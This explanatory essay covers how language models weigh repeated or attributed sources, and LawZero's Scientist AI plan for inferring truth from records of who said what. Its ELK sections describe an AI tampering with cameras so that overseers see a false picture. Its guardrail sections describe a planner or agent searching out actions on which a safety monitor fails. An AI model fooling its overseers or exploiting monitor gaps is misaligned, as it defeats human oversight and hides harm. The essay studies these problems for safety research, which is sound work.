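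They then set one government agency against social media users in three ways. The shift in the table is the average change in preference, in percentage points, relative to a baseline of one table from each side.

| Evidence from social media | Shift | Answer the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 34 | The users' |
| The same two users, credited on one table | 6 | The government's |
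| One user's table, printed twice | 30 | The user's |

Two users making the same claim are stronger evidence than one, whether the claim appears in one table or two. Printing one user's table twice adds no evidence. But the models responded strongly to repeated text and only slightly to the number of sources. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate after hearing it again. A network of sites that copy each other could easily exploit this tendency in the models.

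Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. Retraining worked better. Write U for a prompt without repetition, R for the same prompt with one table repeated, and f and g for the answer probabilities of the original and the retrained model. The retraining minimizes

$$0.2\,D\big(f(U)\,\|\,g(U)\big) + 0.8\,D\big(f(U)\,\|\,g(R)\big),$$

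where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term preserves the model's preferences between sources, and the second penalizes it for changing its answer when a table appears twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition in Gemma-3-4B from 45.9 points to 9.6 when the conflict was between a government source and an unattributed claim. The preference for the government fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. The training used only newspapers and individuals, so the lesson carried over to new types of source.

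Schuster and colleagues tested fairly old models and made them answer without reasoning first. Newer models that do reason first may do better. When the models could also choose "can't be answered", nine of the 13 gave that option an average probability of 20% or less, although there is often no better answer when two tables are equally plausible. The other four, three Qwen models and the largest Llama, gave it between about 30% and 60%. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model significantly preferred one type of source when resolving conflicts but the other type when asked directly which was more credible.

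A prompt can also state a source's reliability as a number. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attached wrong answers to sources described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. By the paper's measure, Gemma followed the wrong answer in 1.3% of cases at 20% reliability and 58.6% at 90%. Claude's rates were 2.6% and 20.3%. Qwen3-32B followed sources with low and high stated reliability at similar rates. Following a source that is right 90% of the time is often reasonable, so a high rate at that level isn't necessarily a fault.

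Low reliability makes a clearer test. Suppose a predictor answers four-option questions, is right with probability a and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. The likelihood ratio for the option it names is then

$$\frac{a}{(1-a)/3}=\frac{3a}{1-a}.$$

At 25% accuracy, which is chance, the ratio is 1 and the prediction should change nothing. At 5% it is 0.16 and at 1% it is 0.03, so the prediction is evidence against the named option. At 0% the named option must be wrong. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested a Gemma and a Qwen model with such statements. Both moved substantially toward the named option at 25% and even at 0%, and further at 1% than at 5%. Mentioning an answer seems to have counted as support for it, much as repeating it does.

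Instructions to ignore a source can fail as well. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models received a reliable and an unreliable source and had to leave the unreliable one out of their summaries. In one pairing of sources, the unreliable one still influenced 43% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 29% by GPT-4o and 24% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What a record of origin leaves open

Even a learner that weighed sources perfectly would need to know who they were. Many web pages don't name an author, and a web address is a poor substitute when thousands of people post on the same site. A forum's average reliability is little help in judging an anonymous post that could be by a hydrologist or a prankster.

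A record can also be false. Suppose a county archive reports fires at 80% of the mills that burned and 2% of those that did not, so a report of a fire has a likelihood ratio of 40. Now suppose that for one mill in ten, the document with the archive's name on it is a forgery that reports a fire whether or not the mill burned. The rates become 82% and 11.8%, and the ratio drops to about 7. If readers can't tell forgeries from genuine documents, the forgeries therefore make the genuine ones less useful too.

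People can also make a false claim look credible by attributing it to a trusted source. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models that read both images and text associate news brands with different levels of credibility, and warns that people could exploit this to launder or suppress content. Whoever controls sources' reliability ratings has similar power. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) argues that such ratings shouldn't decide a fact-checker's verdict, partly because people can reasonably dispute them. A rating can still count as evidence if strong evidence about the claim itself can outweigh it.

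Technical standards deal with some of these problems. PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium, is a format for recording what produced a document, who was responsible and which earlier documents it derives from. Such records could show that ten websites copied one article, but only if the sites fill them in honestly. C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file. Software can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since, which makes forgery much harder. Neither standard certifies that the content is true. If the guidebook's publisher signed the Aldwater entry, we could be confident that the entry was genuine, but its report of a fire would still have a likelihood ratio of 4.

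## How would a model be trained to infer truth from records of who said what?

LawZero's Scientist AI is the fullest current plan for training a model on attributed text to infer the facts behind it. Bengio and others set out the general idea in early 2025. Fornasiere and colleagues described it for non-specialists in March 2026, and Bengio and colleagues gave a formal version that July. The plan starts by converting raw text into attributed records, a step previously called "truthification". It is now called contextualization, which fits better because the step only records who made each claim and doesn't make the claim true.

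Two learned components then use the records. The *Predictor* takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The *Explainer* proposes unobserved statements that would help explain a record, such as one about the writer's possible motive. The March essay calls them the estimator and the generator, and compares them to a trustworthy verifier and an untrusted prover. The Explainer may propose misleading explanations, as long as the Predictor evaluates each one neutrally.

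### From raw text to records

Contextualization turns each item in the raw data into one of two kinds of record. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as verified facts and are written in factual syntax. Everything else becomes a communication act with its source, venue and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². Contextualization records only that the Society made this claim in its FAQ in 2025.

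The Aldwater entry would become "A county guidebook stated in 1950: the mill burned down". Under a strict reading, the insurer's ledger would also consist of communication acts, since a clerk wrote it. It is not yet clear how strict the reading should be. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although researchers inferred this from many studies rather than measuring it directly. Bengio and colleagues want to treat communicated scientific theories as communication acts, so that the model can doubt the current consensus.

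Language models would probably label who said what and produce a set of verified facts. In an interview with Bengio, the host from 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, suggested this approach and proposed that the set start with statements that 99.9% of people accept. Bengio replied that this was the plan. But a statement that nearly everyone accepts is not a measurement or a proof, so counting it as verified would relax the formal definition.

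Bengio expects a small percentage of errors among the verified facts to make little difference. However, a small error rate in sorting can produce a larger one among the facts. Suppose the raw data contain a million assertions and 10,000 verified facts, and the software mislabels one assertion in a thousand as a verified fact. The model then receives 11,000 statements labeled as verified facts, and about 9% of them are unverified assertions.

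Bengio also says that training needs some verified facts, mainly to teach the model factual syntax that people can later use to ask about politics or psychology. Most of these facts would come from computer programs and machine-checked proofs, which are plentiful and hard to dispute. The next section discusses whether syntax learned from programs keeps its meaning in politics.

### Asking for a probability

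The Predictor's target is the posterior

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\frac{P_0(y,x,D)}{P_0(x,D)}.$$

Here y is the statement, x is any context the user wants to take as given, D is the set of all contextualized records, and P₀ is the prior. This is Bayes' rule again, but the prior now covers entire causal models of the world. Each causal model is a program that describes how every variable depends on others, and shorter programs get more weight. Calculating the posterior exactly is not feasible because it would mean weighing every such program against all the data.

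The Predictor, Q, is a neural network that approximates the posterior. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero when Q matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise, but do not specify its formula. Training uses a fixed set of past records and never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

Q can be wrong for two reasons. It may be a poor approximation of the posterior, which more computing can improve, or the posterior itself may be wrong, which only better data or a better prior can correct.

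The Explainer can improve an answer by breaking the question into parts. It proposes a few relevant statements, the Predictor supplies their truth values at random according to its own probabilities, and the system averages over K such samples:

$$Q(y\mid x)\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q(y\mid x,z_k),$$

where z_k is the k-th sample of statements and truth values. For Aldwater, the Explainer might propose "the guidebook's author copied an unreliable newspaper column". Suppose the Predictor thinks this is as likely as not, and gives the fire a probability of 0.15 if he copied and 0.47 if he didn't. The average is 0.31. A person can read the proposed statement and see what the answer rests on.

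Bengio and colleagues argue that a model that only rates statements loses no capability in principle compared with one that writes, because contextualized records contain everything in the original text and more. For example, to predict the word after "the mill at Aldwater", one could ask the model how probable it is that the text continues with any completion starting with "burned". They call this an engineering requirement and have not tested it.

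### The claim must be among the explanations

For most topics outside mathematics and science, the data contain many communication acts and few verified facts. A network could learn to predict these acts from one another without assigning a probability to the claims made in them. Requirement 4.6 of the July paper is meant to prevent this. For every recorded assertion, the Explainer must include the truth of the claim among the possible explanations. It can also include others, such as the author's motives.

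The simplest version of such training shows how this could teach the model something. Write m for "the mill burned down" and r for the record that the guidebook said so. The probability the Predictor gives the record is then

$$Q(r)=Q(m)\,Q(r\mid m)+\big(1-Q(m)\big)\,Q(r\mid\text{not }m).$$

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded data more probable. How strongly it pushes Q(m) up or down is given by the slope

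$$\frac{\partial\log Q(r)}{\partial Q(m)}=\frac{Q(r\mid m)-Q(r\mid\text{not }m)}{Q(r)}.$$

With the guidebook's rates of 0.8 and 0.2 and a Q(m) of 0.1, an entry that mentions a fire pushes Q(m) up with a strength of 0.6/0.26, or about 2.3. An entry that mentions no fire, if the data record it, pushes Q(m) down with a strength of 0.6/0.74, or about 0.8. If the guidebook describes 100 mills in a county and mentions fires at 26 of them, the pushes total 60 in each direction and cancel. A network with no other information about the mills would therefore settle on the correct prior of 10%.

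The calculation takes the rates of 0.8 and 0.2 as given. The network would have to learn them from other sources that cover the same mills, or from verified facts.

If the two rates are equal, the slope is zero. The Predictor still has to give the claim a probability, but the report provides no information about what that probability should be. Requirement 4.6 therefore guarantees that the model assigns a probability to a claim, but not that the reports contain any evidence about whether the claim is true.

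The requirement can also apply to second-hand reports. If the guidebook says that a newspaper reported the fire in 1932, its claim is that the newspaper said so. That claim describes an unobserved communication act, so the Explainer would next have to consider whether the newspaper was right. Repeating this step traces the chain of sources back to the fire.

### From a table of sources to a model of the world

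The simple formula for Q(r) has the same form as Dawid and Skene's model with a single source. LawZero's plan keeps that structure but replaces most of the parts:

| | Truth discovery | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A table of sources, items and values | Attributed statements in ordinary language, plus verified facts |
| Hidden variables | The truth of each claim in the table | Any statement about the world |
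| What explains a source's errors | Error rates, and sometimes copying | Causes such as beliefs, motives, teachers and owners |
| Prior | Starting counts for rates and truths | A preference for short causal models |
| Method | Expectation-maximization or Gibbs sampling | A neural network trained with help from the Explainer |
| Output | Probabilities for claims in the table | A probability for any statement, including ones nobody has asserted |

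A causal model can represent changes in a source's accuracy, which a fixed error rate can't. Suppose a newspaper is right 90% of the time until a new owner takes over, and then 60% of the time. If the two periods are equally long, a method with one rate per source would estimate about 75% accuracy, which is too low for the old issues and too high for the new ones. A model that includes the change of owner could separate the periods, and might predict that the next newspaper the same owner buys will get worse too. Bengio and colleagues require that the mechanisms governing the future already operated in the past, which would justify such a prediction.

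The Predictor also isn't limited to a fixed list of sources. A truth-discovery algorithm has to give a new website default starting counts, or a starting rating based on a few chosen features. The Predictor could use anything it can learn from the data about the author, the venue and the date. For instance, it might give a ferry company's timetable more weight than its advertisements, even if it had no earlier records from that company.

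The theorem that three informative sources are usually enough applies to a model with two hidden classes and conditionally independent sources. No comparable theorem covers a model flexible enough to invent any number of causes. Bengio and colleagues instead assume that the data eventually reveal as much about the correct causal models as all observable facts could. They say that a model can generally do no better than infer the probability of things nobody can observe directly, such as people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs.

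### A flood of flat-Earth posts

To illustrate the plan, Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text claiming that the Earth is flat. They argue that an ordinary language model trained on this text would repeat the claim, and that each additional copy would make the problem worse. With contextualized data, the model would instead learn from each copy about the people who make the claim.

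A calculation shows when this works. Suppose surveys and satellite data put the odds against a flat Earth at a billion to one. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that a movement exists that would promote the idea whatever the Earth's shape, and that such a movement produces a flood of posts half the time. A flood is certain if the Earth is flat, and doesn't occur if the Earth is round and there is no movement.

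On a round Earth, the probability of a flood is 1% times one half, or 0.5%. The flood is 200 times more probable if the Earth is flat, so the odds against a flat Earth, which were a billion to one, drop to five million to one. The probability that a movement exists rises from 1% to nearly 100%. The flood therefore counts slightly in favor of a flat Earth, though another million posts from the same movement would add nothing. The flood mainly changes what the model infers about the people posting.

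The result depends on the model being able to consider that a flat-Earth movement might have produced the posts. If it treated them as independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, about 2,100 posts would raise the odds of a flat Earth to even. Labeling each post as a communication act wouldn't prevent this error. The model also has to recognize that the posts share a cause, and accurate records of their authors, venues and dates would help it do so.

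It depends even more on the other evidence. If a claim about an obscure official were as likely to be true as false beforehand, and all the other numbers stayed the same, the same flood would raise the claim's probability to 99.5%, and that of a movement only from 1% to 1.5%. The simplest explanation would be that people are repeating the claim because it is true. Even if such movements were common enough to give this one a prior of 50%, the claim would still reach 80%. The flat Earth is therefore an easy case, and data voids like those the Pravda network exploits are much harder.

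The interviewer for 80,000 Hours objected that today's language models already reject most conspiracy theories, however often people repeat them. Bengio agreed, except when the model is playing the part of a believer, but said that models do absorb errors most people share, such as prejudices. He expects the Scientist AI to resist these better because its explanations must fit everything else it has seen. Resisting shared errors seems harder than the flat-Earth case, since the model can't attribute them to a small group of unusual people. If nearly everyone thinks one group drives badly, the model will need something like accident records to learn otherwise.

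Bengio and colleagues say that the model would have partial protection against planted documents, because it would treat each one only as evidence that someone wrote it. They acknowledge that this does not rule out attacks on the contextualizer itself. If an attacker got a false claim filed as a verified fact, the model would not weigh the claim's sources.

### Do facts explain reports better than other reports do?

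The plan relies on Assumption 4.10, that with enough data the most probable causal models typically give facts about the world a central role in explaining what people say. Bengio and colleagues argue that the state of the world generally causes people's beliefs, which cause what they say. A single fact, such as a compound having some property, can also explain statements in many places. Facts also constrain one another, whereas two people can contradict each other and the records of what they said can both be accurate.

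Suppose 20 independent sources, each right 90% of the time, answer a yes-or-no question whose true answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Recording their answers as if they were unrelated coin flips takes 20 bits. A model with a variable for the true answer needs only about 10.4 bits, one for the true answer and 0.47 for whether each source is wrong. This saves about 9.6 bits on every such question.

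But a model without a variable for truth can achieve the same saving. After seeing several sources say yes, it can predict that the next one will probably say yes too. Predicting each report from the ones before it can produce any set of probabilities that a model with hidden variables assigns to the reports. So better prediction of the reports is not enough to favor a model that represents facts.

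The preference for short causal models would favor explaining records by a fact they share, especially if that fact also predicts new measurements. If 20 kinds of record, such as laboratory notes, patents and warning labels for the same compound, all depend on one fact, a model can explain them with 20 links to that fact. Linking every kind of record directly to every other takes 190. Bengio made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, saying that scientific theories describe properties of the world, not chains of people saying things.

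The assumption holds less well for rumours, where earlier reports can predict what people say far better than the truth does. Suppose the first person to tell a story about a fire is right 60% of the time, and nine others each repeat the version they heard from the previous teller, with a 5% chance of reversing it. If true and false stories are equally common, knowing whether the fire happened would save about 0.03 bits in predicting the first report. Knowing the previous teller's version would save about 0.71 bits on each of the other nine, or 6.4 bits altogether.

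Doctrine causes a similar problem. Members of a religious order might all say that their founder was born in the year 412 because they all learned it from the same book. Membership of the order then predicts almost perfectly what someone will say about the date, and whether the date is correct makes almost no difference.

Bengio and colleagues can answer both cases, because they hold that one communication act influences another through facts, such as the beliefs it creates in a listener. Membership of an order is also a fact. Neither case therefore contradicts Assumption 4.10 as they word it, since the best explanation still refers to properties of the world.

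But assuming that some facts will explain what people say doesn't help with the founder's birth year, because those facts need not include the one being asserted. For the order, Requirement 4.6 would put "the founder was born in 412" on the list of explanations, but its slope would be close to zero. The same is true of flat-Earth posts, but there the model has plenty of other evidence.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that where there is too little data, the model would give a probability far from 0 and 1. It would be right to do so for the founder's birth year if it accounted for how the order's members learned it. If it missed their common source, it would instead become very confident, so the method could fail through overconfidence as well as low confidence.

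The July paper describes the assumption as one to test in any working system. It suggests inspecting the Explainer's proposals and checking whether the model's answers about a claim are consistent with its answers about who asserts it. Rumours and doctrines would make good test cases if researchers already knew whether they were true and how they had spread.

### Learning causes without experiments

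Critics of the Scientist AI doubt that a model can learn cause and effect by reading. Suppose 20 of the county's hundred mills had a night watchman, and six of those burned, compared with four of the other 80. The watchmen's lamps may have started the fires, or owners may have hired watchmen where flour dust already made a fire likely. Both explanations fit the figures exactly, but they imply different outcomes if the owners dismissed the watchmen. We would expect about one fire at those 20 mills if the lamps were to blame, but still six if the dust was.

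More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. Knowing that causes come before their effects helps, and Bengio and colleagues restrict their causal models accordingly. This rules out the fires as a cause of the hiring, but it doesn't distinguish between the lamps and the dust as possible causes.

The best reply is that a model can learn from experiments it didn't run. If an insurer had once assigned watchmen to mills by lottery, a model could use a record of the results to tell the two explanations apart. Libraries contain many descriptions of medical trials and engineering tests. Running a program with one input changed is also an experiment, and its result is verified. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the model could train on what happened after any agent took an action. People also write down what they think caused a fire, and the model can weigh those claims like any others.

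This answers the claim that reading can never reveal causes, but the model still depends on the experiments that people chose to run and report. Most of these experiments would enter the data as communication acts, so selective reporting is a problem here too, as it was with the firm that runs 20 trials and announces only the one that succeeded. A model that misjudged how selectively a journal publishes would also misjudge causes.

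Where the records don't settle a question, the posterior keeps both explanations. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the Scientist AI would average over two theories that fit the data equally well and would have no drive to run an experiment to distinguish them. If the lamp and dust explanations are equally probable, it would predict 3.5 fires after the watchmen leave, though neither explanation predicts that number. That average accurately summarizes the evidence, but a mill owner would learn more by sending the watchmen away and counting the fires.

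Critics add that systems able to experiment will therefore learn faster. Bengio answers that a good predictor can estimate how much each possible experiment would reveal, and that an agent built around it could then choose informative experiments that are unlikely to harm anyone. The July paper doesn't cover how to design such agents. So this is a serious objection to using the Predictor alone as a scientist, but a weaker one to using it to judge claims that people have already investigated.

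### What exists so far

The July paper gives a list of requirements, without a working system or a finished algorithm for contextualization.

The accuracy claims for the Predictor hold only in the limit of enough data and computing. Bengio and colleagues prove that confident mistakes, such as answering above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, become vanishingly rare as training continues. The proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask, and the result follows almost immediately from that assumption. It doesn't tell a developer how much training is enough. They also prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but the bound is reassuring only if two quantities are small. They argue that both are small but have not measured them.

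No published experiment on the full method had been found by late November 2026. At that time, LawZero's *Research* page listed three papers: the original 2025 proposal, the March essay, and a study of whether language models can detect noise added to their internal activations. None of them tests contextualization. The page also omitted the July paper, so the lack of a listed experiment is only weak evidence that none exists.

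Bengio described two kinds of planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. In the first, LawZero would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would train an existing language model further on contextualized data and measure whether it becomes more honest without becoming less capable. The second approach is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees don't apply to it. Measuring capability has also proved difficult. Bengio said that even a little further training on anything lowers most open models' benchmark scores, probably because their developers fitted them too closely to the benchmarks.

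On July 27, 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated an unspecified amount of computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for much more. Bengio thought that hundreds of millions would be enough for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions.

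## Would a variable named "X is true" really track the truth of X?

LawZero's Predictor would return a probability for "the Aldwater mill burned down" even if its training data contained no verified fact about the mill. But what a hidden variable means depends on its role in explaining the data, not on its name. For the six partisan newspapers, the variable named "true" tracked the government's line, because that best explained the reports.

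Informed opinion is a more plausible substitute for truth than a party line. A variable labelled "X is true" might stand for "well-informed people believe X". For most claims the two have the same value, so a developer could use the model for a long time without noticing the substitution. They differ when informed people are wrong, which is when an independent judge of truth would be most useful.

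### Two reporters with the same answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes this ambiguity. In its example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may then contain the information that the cameras are wrong, even though its predicted images look fine. The problem of getting that information out is known as ELK.

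Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains the report's main example, in which an AI guards a diamond. A thief might steal the diamond and tape a photograph of it over the camera lens. To find out whether the diamond is still there, the developers add a *reporter*, an extra output that draws on the AI's internal state, and train it on questions that people have answered. Two different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* reads the diamond's location from the internal state and reports it. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the camera would say.

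If people answered every training question correctly, the two reporters would give the same answers and have the same loss. Any mistake favors the simulator, because the simulator reproduces it. Suppose each reporter gives its top answer a probability of 99%. One mistake then multiplies the odds of the simulator over the translator by 99, and three multiply them by nearly a million.

The developers could ask someone who knows about the taped photograph to label those cases, but this only covers tricks a person can think of. They could also penalize complicated reporters, in the hope that simulating a human mind takes more machinery than looking up where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues reply that translation could be the more complicated task, because if the AI represents the room atom by atom, finding the diamond among the atoms may be harder than predicting what a person would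 say. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state. A simulator could still earn the reward by using the internal state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

LawZero's design avoids part of this problem. A false statement recorded as a communication act isn't a wrong label, and users can ask about opinions separately. But Bengio told 80,000 Hours that on most topics people want to ask about, the data contain only communication acts. On those topics the model never observes whether X is true, so it has to learn what "X is true" stands for from the communication acts that the variable helps to explain.

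### An error that every expert shares

The doctors who all learned from one textbook show how truth and informed opinion can differ. Suppose 20 doctors answer many yes-or-no questions. The book is wrong about one question in ten, and each doctor misremembers it one time in twenty. We can compare two candidate variables, the book's answer and the truth, by counting the bits needed to record the variable's value for each question, which takes one bit, and then encode each doctor's answer separately given that value. The total is 6.7 bits per question for the book's answer and 12.7 for the truth. Once we have the book's answer, adding the truth as a second variable doesn't help predict the doctors' answers, because they depend only on the book.

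The result changes if the records also contain ten laboratory measurements per question, each right 99% of the time. Encoding the ten measurements separately, given only what the book says, takes about 4.9 bits per question. Adding a variable for the truth reduces this to about 1.3 bits, including the bits needed to record where the book is wrong. With only one measurement per question, the extra variable saves nothing. Separating truth from opinion therefore helps a model when several observations depend on the facts independently of the experts.

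The two meanings also lead to different probabilities. If all 20 doctors say that an untested treatment works, the probability that informed people believe it works is close to 1, but the probability that it does work is still only about 0.9. An honest model couldn't identify which of the book's claims were wrong, but its answers would allow for some being wrong.

### Why the words might keep their meaning

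Bengio and colleagues call their solution *semantic anchoring*. The words "the treatment works" name the hidden variable and also appear inside every record of someone making that claim. The model has to use the same variable to explain paraphrases, translations, measurements, statements that follow from the claim or contradict it, and what people in many fields, periods and languages have said. A meaning other than the ordinary one might fit some of these records, but it would take extra description to specify and would have to predict the data well enough to make up for that.

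The argument works best against meanings that change with the subject. Suppose that in chemistry, where measurements are plentiful, "X is true" meant that X is true, but in history it meant that informed people believe X. The model would need a rule for where one meaning stops and the other starts, and a way to handle evidence that crosses the boundary, such as a chemist's dating of a historical document. The model already needs a variable for "most historians think that X", so it has no obvious use for a second copy named "X is true".

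Ordinary text also contains many sentences like "doctors believed the treatment worked, but it didn't". If "the treatment worked" meant only that doctors believed it did, such sentences would contradict themselves.

### Does informed opinion fit the data just as well?

Many of these anchors fit informed opinion as well as they fit truth. People who believe a claim usually believe its paraphrases and translations, accept what obviously follows from it and reject what contradicts it. Histories of error rule out "what doctors believed at the time" as a meaning, but they don't rule out "what the best-informed people believe now", because those people also say that the old treatment failed. Consistency tests had the same weakness when researchers used them to look for a truth direction inside language models.

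Mathematics and computer programs are much better for separating truth from what people believe. Before a program runs, nobody has an opinion about the thousandth digit it will print, so a model can't predict that digit from people's beliefs. In laboratory science, measurements sometimes contradict what everyone expected.

History and psychology have fewer such anchors. Suppose everyone in Aldwater believed that the miller had burned down his own mill for the insurance money. If he did, his plan would help explain both his actions and the gossip, so an insurance policy dated a week before the fire would be evidence about the plan itself. But if only the gossip survives, the village's opinion fully explains the records, and adding a variable for the miller's guilt doesn't explain them any better.

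The description-length argument also resembles the penalty on complicated reporters, so a similar objection applies. A model's most accurate account of a disease might involve thousands of proteins, and linking "the patient is healthy" to that account could take more description than linking it to what a doctor would say. The model has to predict what doctors say anyway, because so much of its data consists of such statements, so simulating informed people adds little complexity. LawZero can reply that predicting doctors well also requires some understanding of patients' health. Whether one meaning is easier to learn than the other is an empirical question, and Bengio and colleagues say that experiments must check their assumptions about it.

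When asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the meaning of the hidden variables might drift. He has arguments that it should not, but said he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested checking that the variables mean what they would mean to a normal language model. This would catch a variable whose meaning had drifted from "healthy" to "wealthy", but it is a poor check for drift toward human opinion, because normal language models learn by predicting what people say.

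Bengio and colleagues argue that any remaining drift is dangerous only if it makes the model underestimate harm in a coordinated way. They expect this to be rare because nothing in training rewards it. That expectation is reasonable for scattered misunderstandings, but drift toward informed opinion would be systematic. The model would rate a plan safe whenever experts would, so it would miss every harmful plan that fooled them. This could happen without any training signal that favors harm, because informed opinion is an easy variable to learn.

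### Trusting only the confident answers

Bengio doesn't claim to solve ELK completely. In the talk, he treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true" if the probability is close enough to 1, "false" if it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. The Predictor may answer "unknown" even when it contains the information needed to decide, but he argues that its confident answers can be trusted. Anyone using it to screen an AI agent's actions could then block every action it doesn't confidently rate as safe.

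The July paper calls this property *epistemic caution*. Write Q for the Predictor's answer to a question and P for the exact posterior given the training data. For a margin ρ between 0 and 1, the Predictor fails on a question if

$$\left(Q>1-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ and }\ P<1-\rho\right)\quad\text{or}\quad\left(Q<\tfrac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ and }\ P>\rho\right).$$

If ρ is 0.1, the Predictor fails when its answer is above 0.95 but the posterior is below 0.9, or when its answer is below 0.05 but the posterior is above 0.1. It is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of people's questions on which it fails approaches zero as training continues.

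The proof uses the fact that Q and P differ by more than ρ/2 in every failure. Under Assumption 4.13, the share of questions on which they differ by more than some margin δ goes to zero as training continues, and δ itself also shrinks to zero. Once δ is smaller than ρ/2, every failure is among those increasingly rare questions.

Rare failures can still matter if something searches for them. If the Predictor failed on one question in a million and a planner tried ten million actions, we would expect it to fail on about ten of them, and the planner might prefer exactly those actions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent trained separately from its guardrail could find such loopholes. He wants to train both together, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit questions on which the guardrail is uncertain.

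The definition also compares the Predictor with the posterior, not with the world. If the posterior doesn't account for the doctors having learned from the same textbook, a Predictor that assigns high probability to the textbook's mistakes doesn't count as failing.

The definition also doesn't specify what the variable means. If "this plan is safe" stands for "experts would call this plan safe", the Predictor can be perfectly cautious and still answer the wrong question. Bengio and colleagues address this with a separate assumption, *semantic coverage*: the Predictor doesn't confidently exclude the intended meaning unless the data prove it wrong, and any remaining ambiguity makes its answers less certain. Suppose a plan has a 98% chance of looking safe to experts and a 70% chance of being safe. If the Predictor gives each meaning equal weight, it outputs 0.84, and a guardrail that requires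 0.95 blocks the plan. But if it gives the intended meaning a weight of only 10%, it outputs 0.952 and the plan goes ahead.

Most questions about future harm have no certain answer yet, so Bengio proposes asking about the probability instead. It may be uncertain whether a dam will fail next year, but the claim "the posterior probability that the dam will fail is between 0.9 and 0.95" is already true or false, given the data and the prior. With enough computing power, the Predictor could learn to judge such claims confidently.

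Critics raised the problem of meaning well before the July paper. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* had said that we must avoid confidently wrong predictions of harm from a superintelligent AI. In *Bengio's alignment proposal*, a LessWrong discussion of that post, one commenter wrote that the idea "does not bypass ELK, it has to face the difficulty head on". Another compared the main difficulty to ontology misidentification, a failure to match the AI's concepts to human ones. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, also describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

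This criticism is serious because a model that is confident about an unfamiliar plan might be correctly predicting that the plan is safe, or it might be predicting that the plan would look safe to people. If both meanings fit the training data equally well, we can't tell from the data which one the model is using. The model could answer "unknown" in all such cases, but then it wouldn't help with plans that people don't already understand.

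Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully resolved ELK, since the network could hold beliefs that never appear in its statements. They point out that the Explainer must state its reasons in ordinary language, and that training penalizes reasons whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. This should expose an argument that doesn't support its conclusion. These checks are less useful against informed opinion, which is usually fairly coherent even when wrong.

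### Who decides what is verified?

Verified facts tie "X is true" to the world most directly. The people who design contextualization choose these facts, and their choice partly determines what the variable means everywhere else.

The 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested counting a statement as verified if 99.9% of people accept it. Even if all such statements are true, the model couldn't learn from them to tell truth from popular belief, because the two always agree. A million more uncontroversial facts wouldn't help. The model would be in the same position as a reporter whose human teachers never made a mistake. Measurements that surprised the experts would be much more useful.

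An error among the verified facts is also hard to correct. The formal framework assumes that only true statements are observed, so a verified claim has a posterior of 1. Suppose the insurer's ledger wrongly lists the Aldwater mill as burned. If the model instead treats the ledger as a source that is right 99.9% of the time, the entry raises the probability of a fire from 10% to about 99%. Four independent witnesses then say they later saw the old mill standing. Each report is ten times more likely if there was no fire, so together they lower the probability to about 1%.

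If the ledger entry counts as verified, its probability stays at 1 whatever the witnesses say. The model then has to treat all four witnesses as wrong, so it gives less weight to their other reports. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors of this kind and suggest checking data quality and having the model abstain more often. It might be better to treat even measurements as very reliable reports, so that later evidence could correct them, but the data would then contain fewer claims whose truth is given.

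### Claims that may have no truth value

Bengio and colleagues would record "torture is wrong" as a communication act, just like "Red is the best color". The claim that a particular person said it is true or false under any theory of ethics, so recording it doesn't require settling whether moral claims can be true. If moral claims have truth values, Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that the model would find them.

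This explains how to record moral claims, but not what the model should do when someone asks about one. The Explainer has to consider the truth of every claim a speaker asserts. If "torture is wrong" counts as a claim, it gets a truth variable, and no measurement or proof can distinguish that variable from the approval of informed people. If it doesn't count, someone has to draw a line between moral and factual claims, and many ordinary sentences are both. For example, "The miller treated his workers cruelly" both describes and condemns what he did.

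Vague words cause a milder problem. Suppose the model gives "the Aldwater mill was large" a probability of 0.6. The uncertainty may be about how many floors the mill had or, if the model gives three floors a probability near 1, about whether three floors make a mill large. A user can avoid the ambiguity by asking whether the mill had more than three floors.

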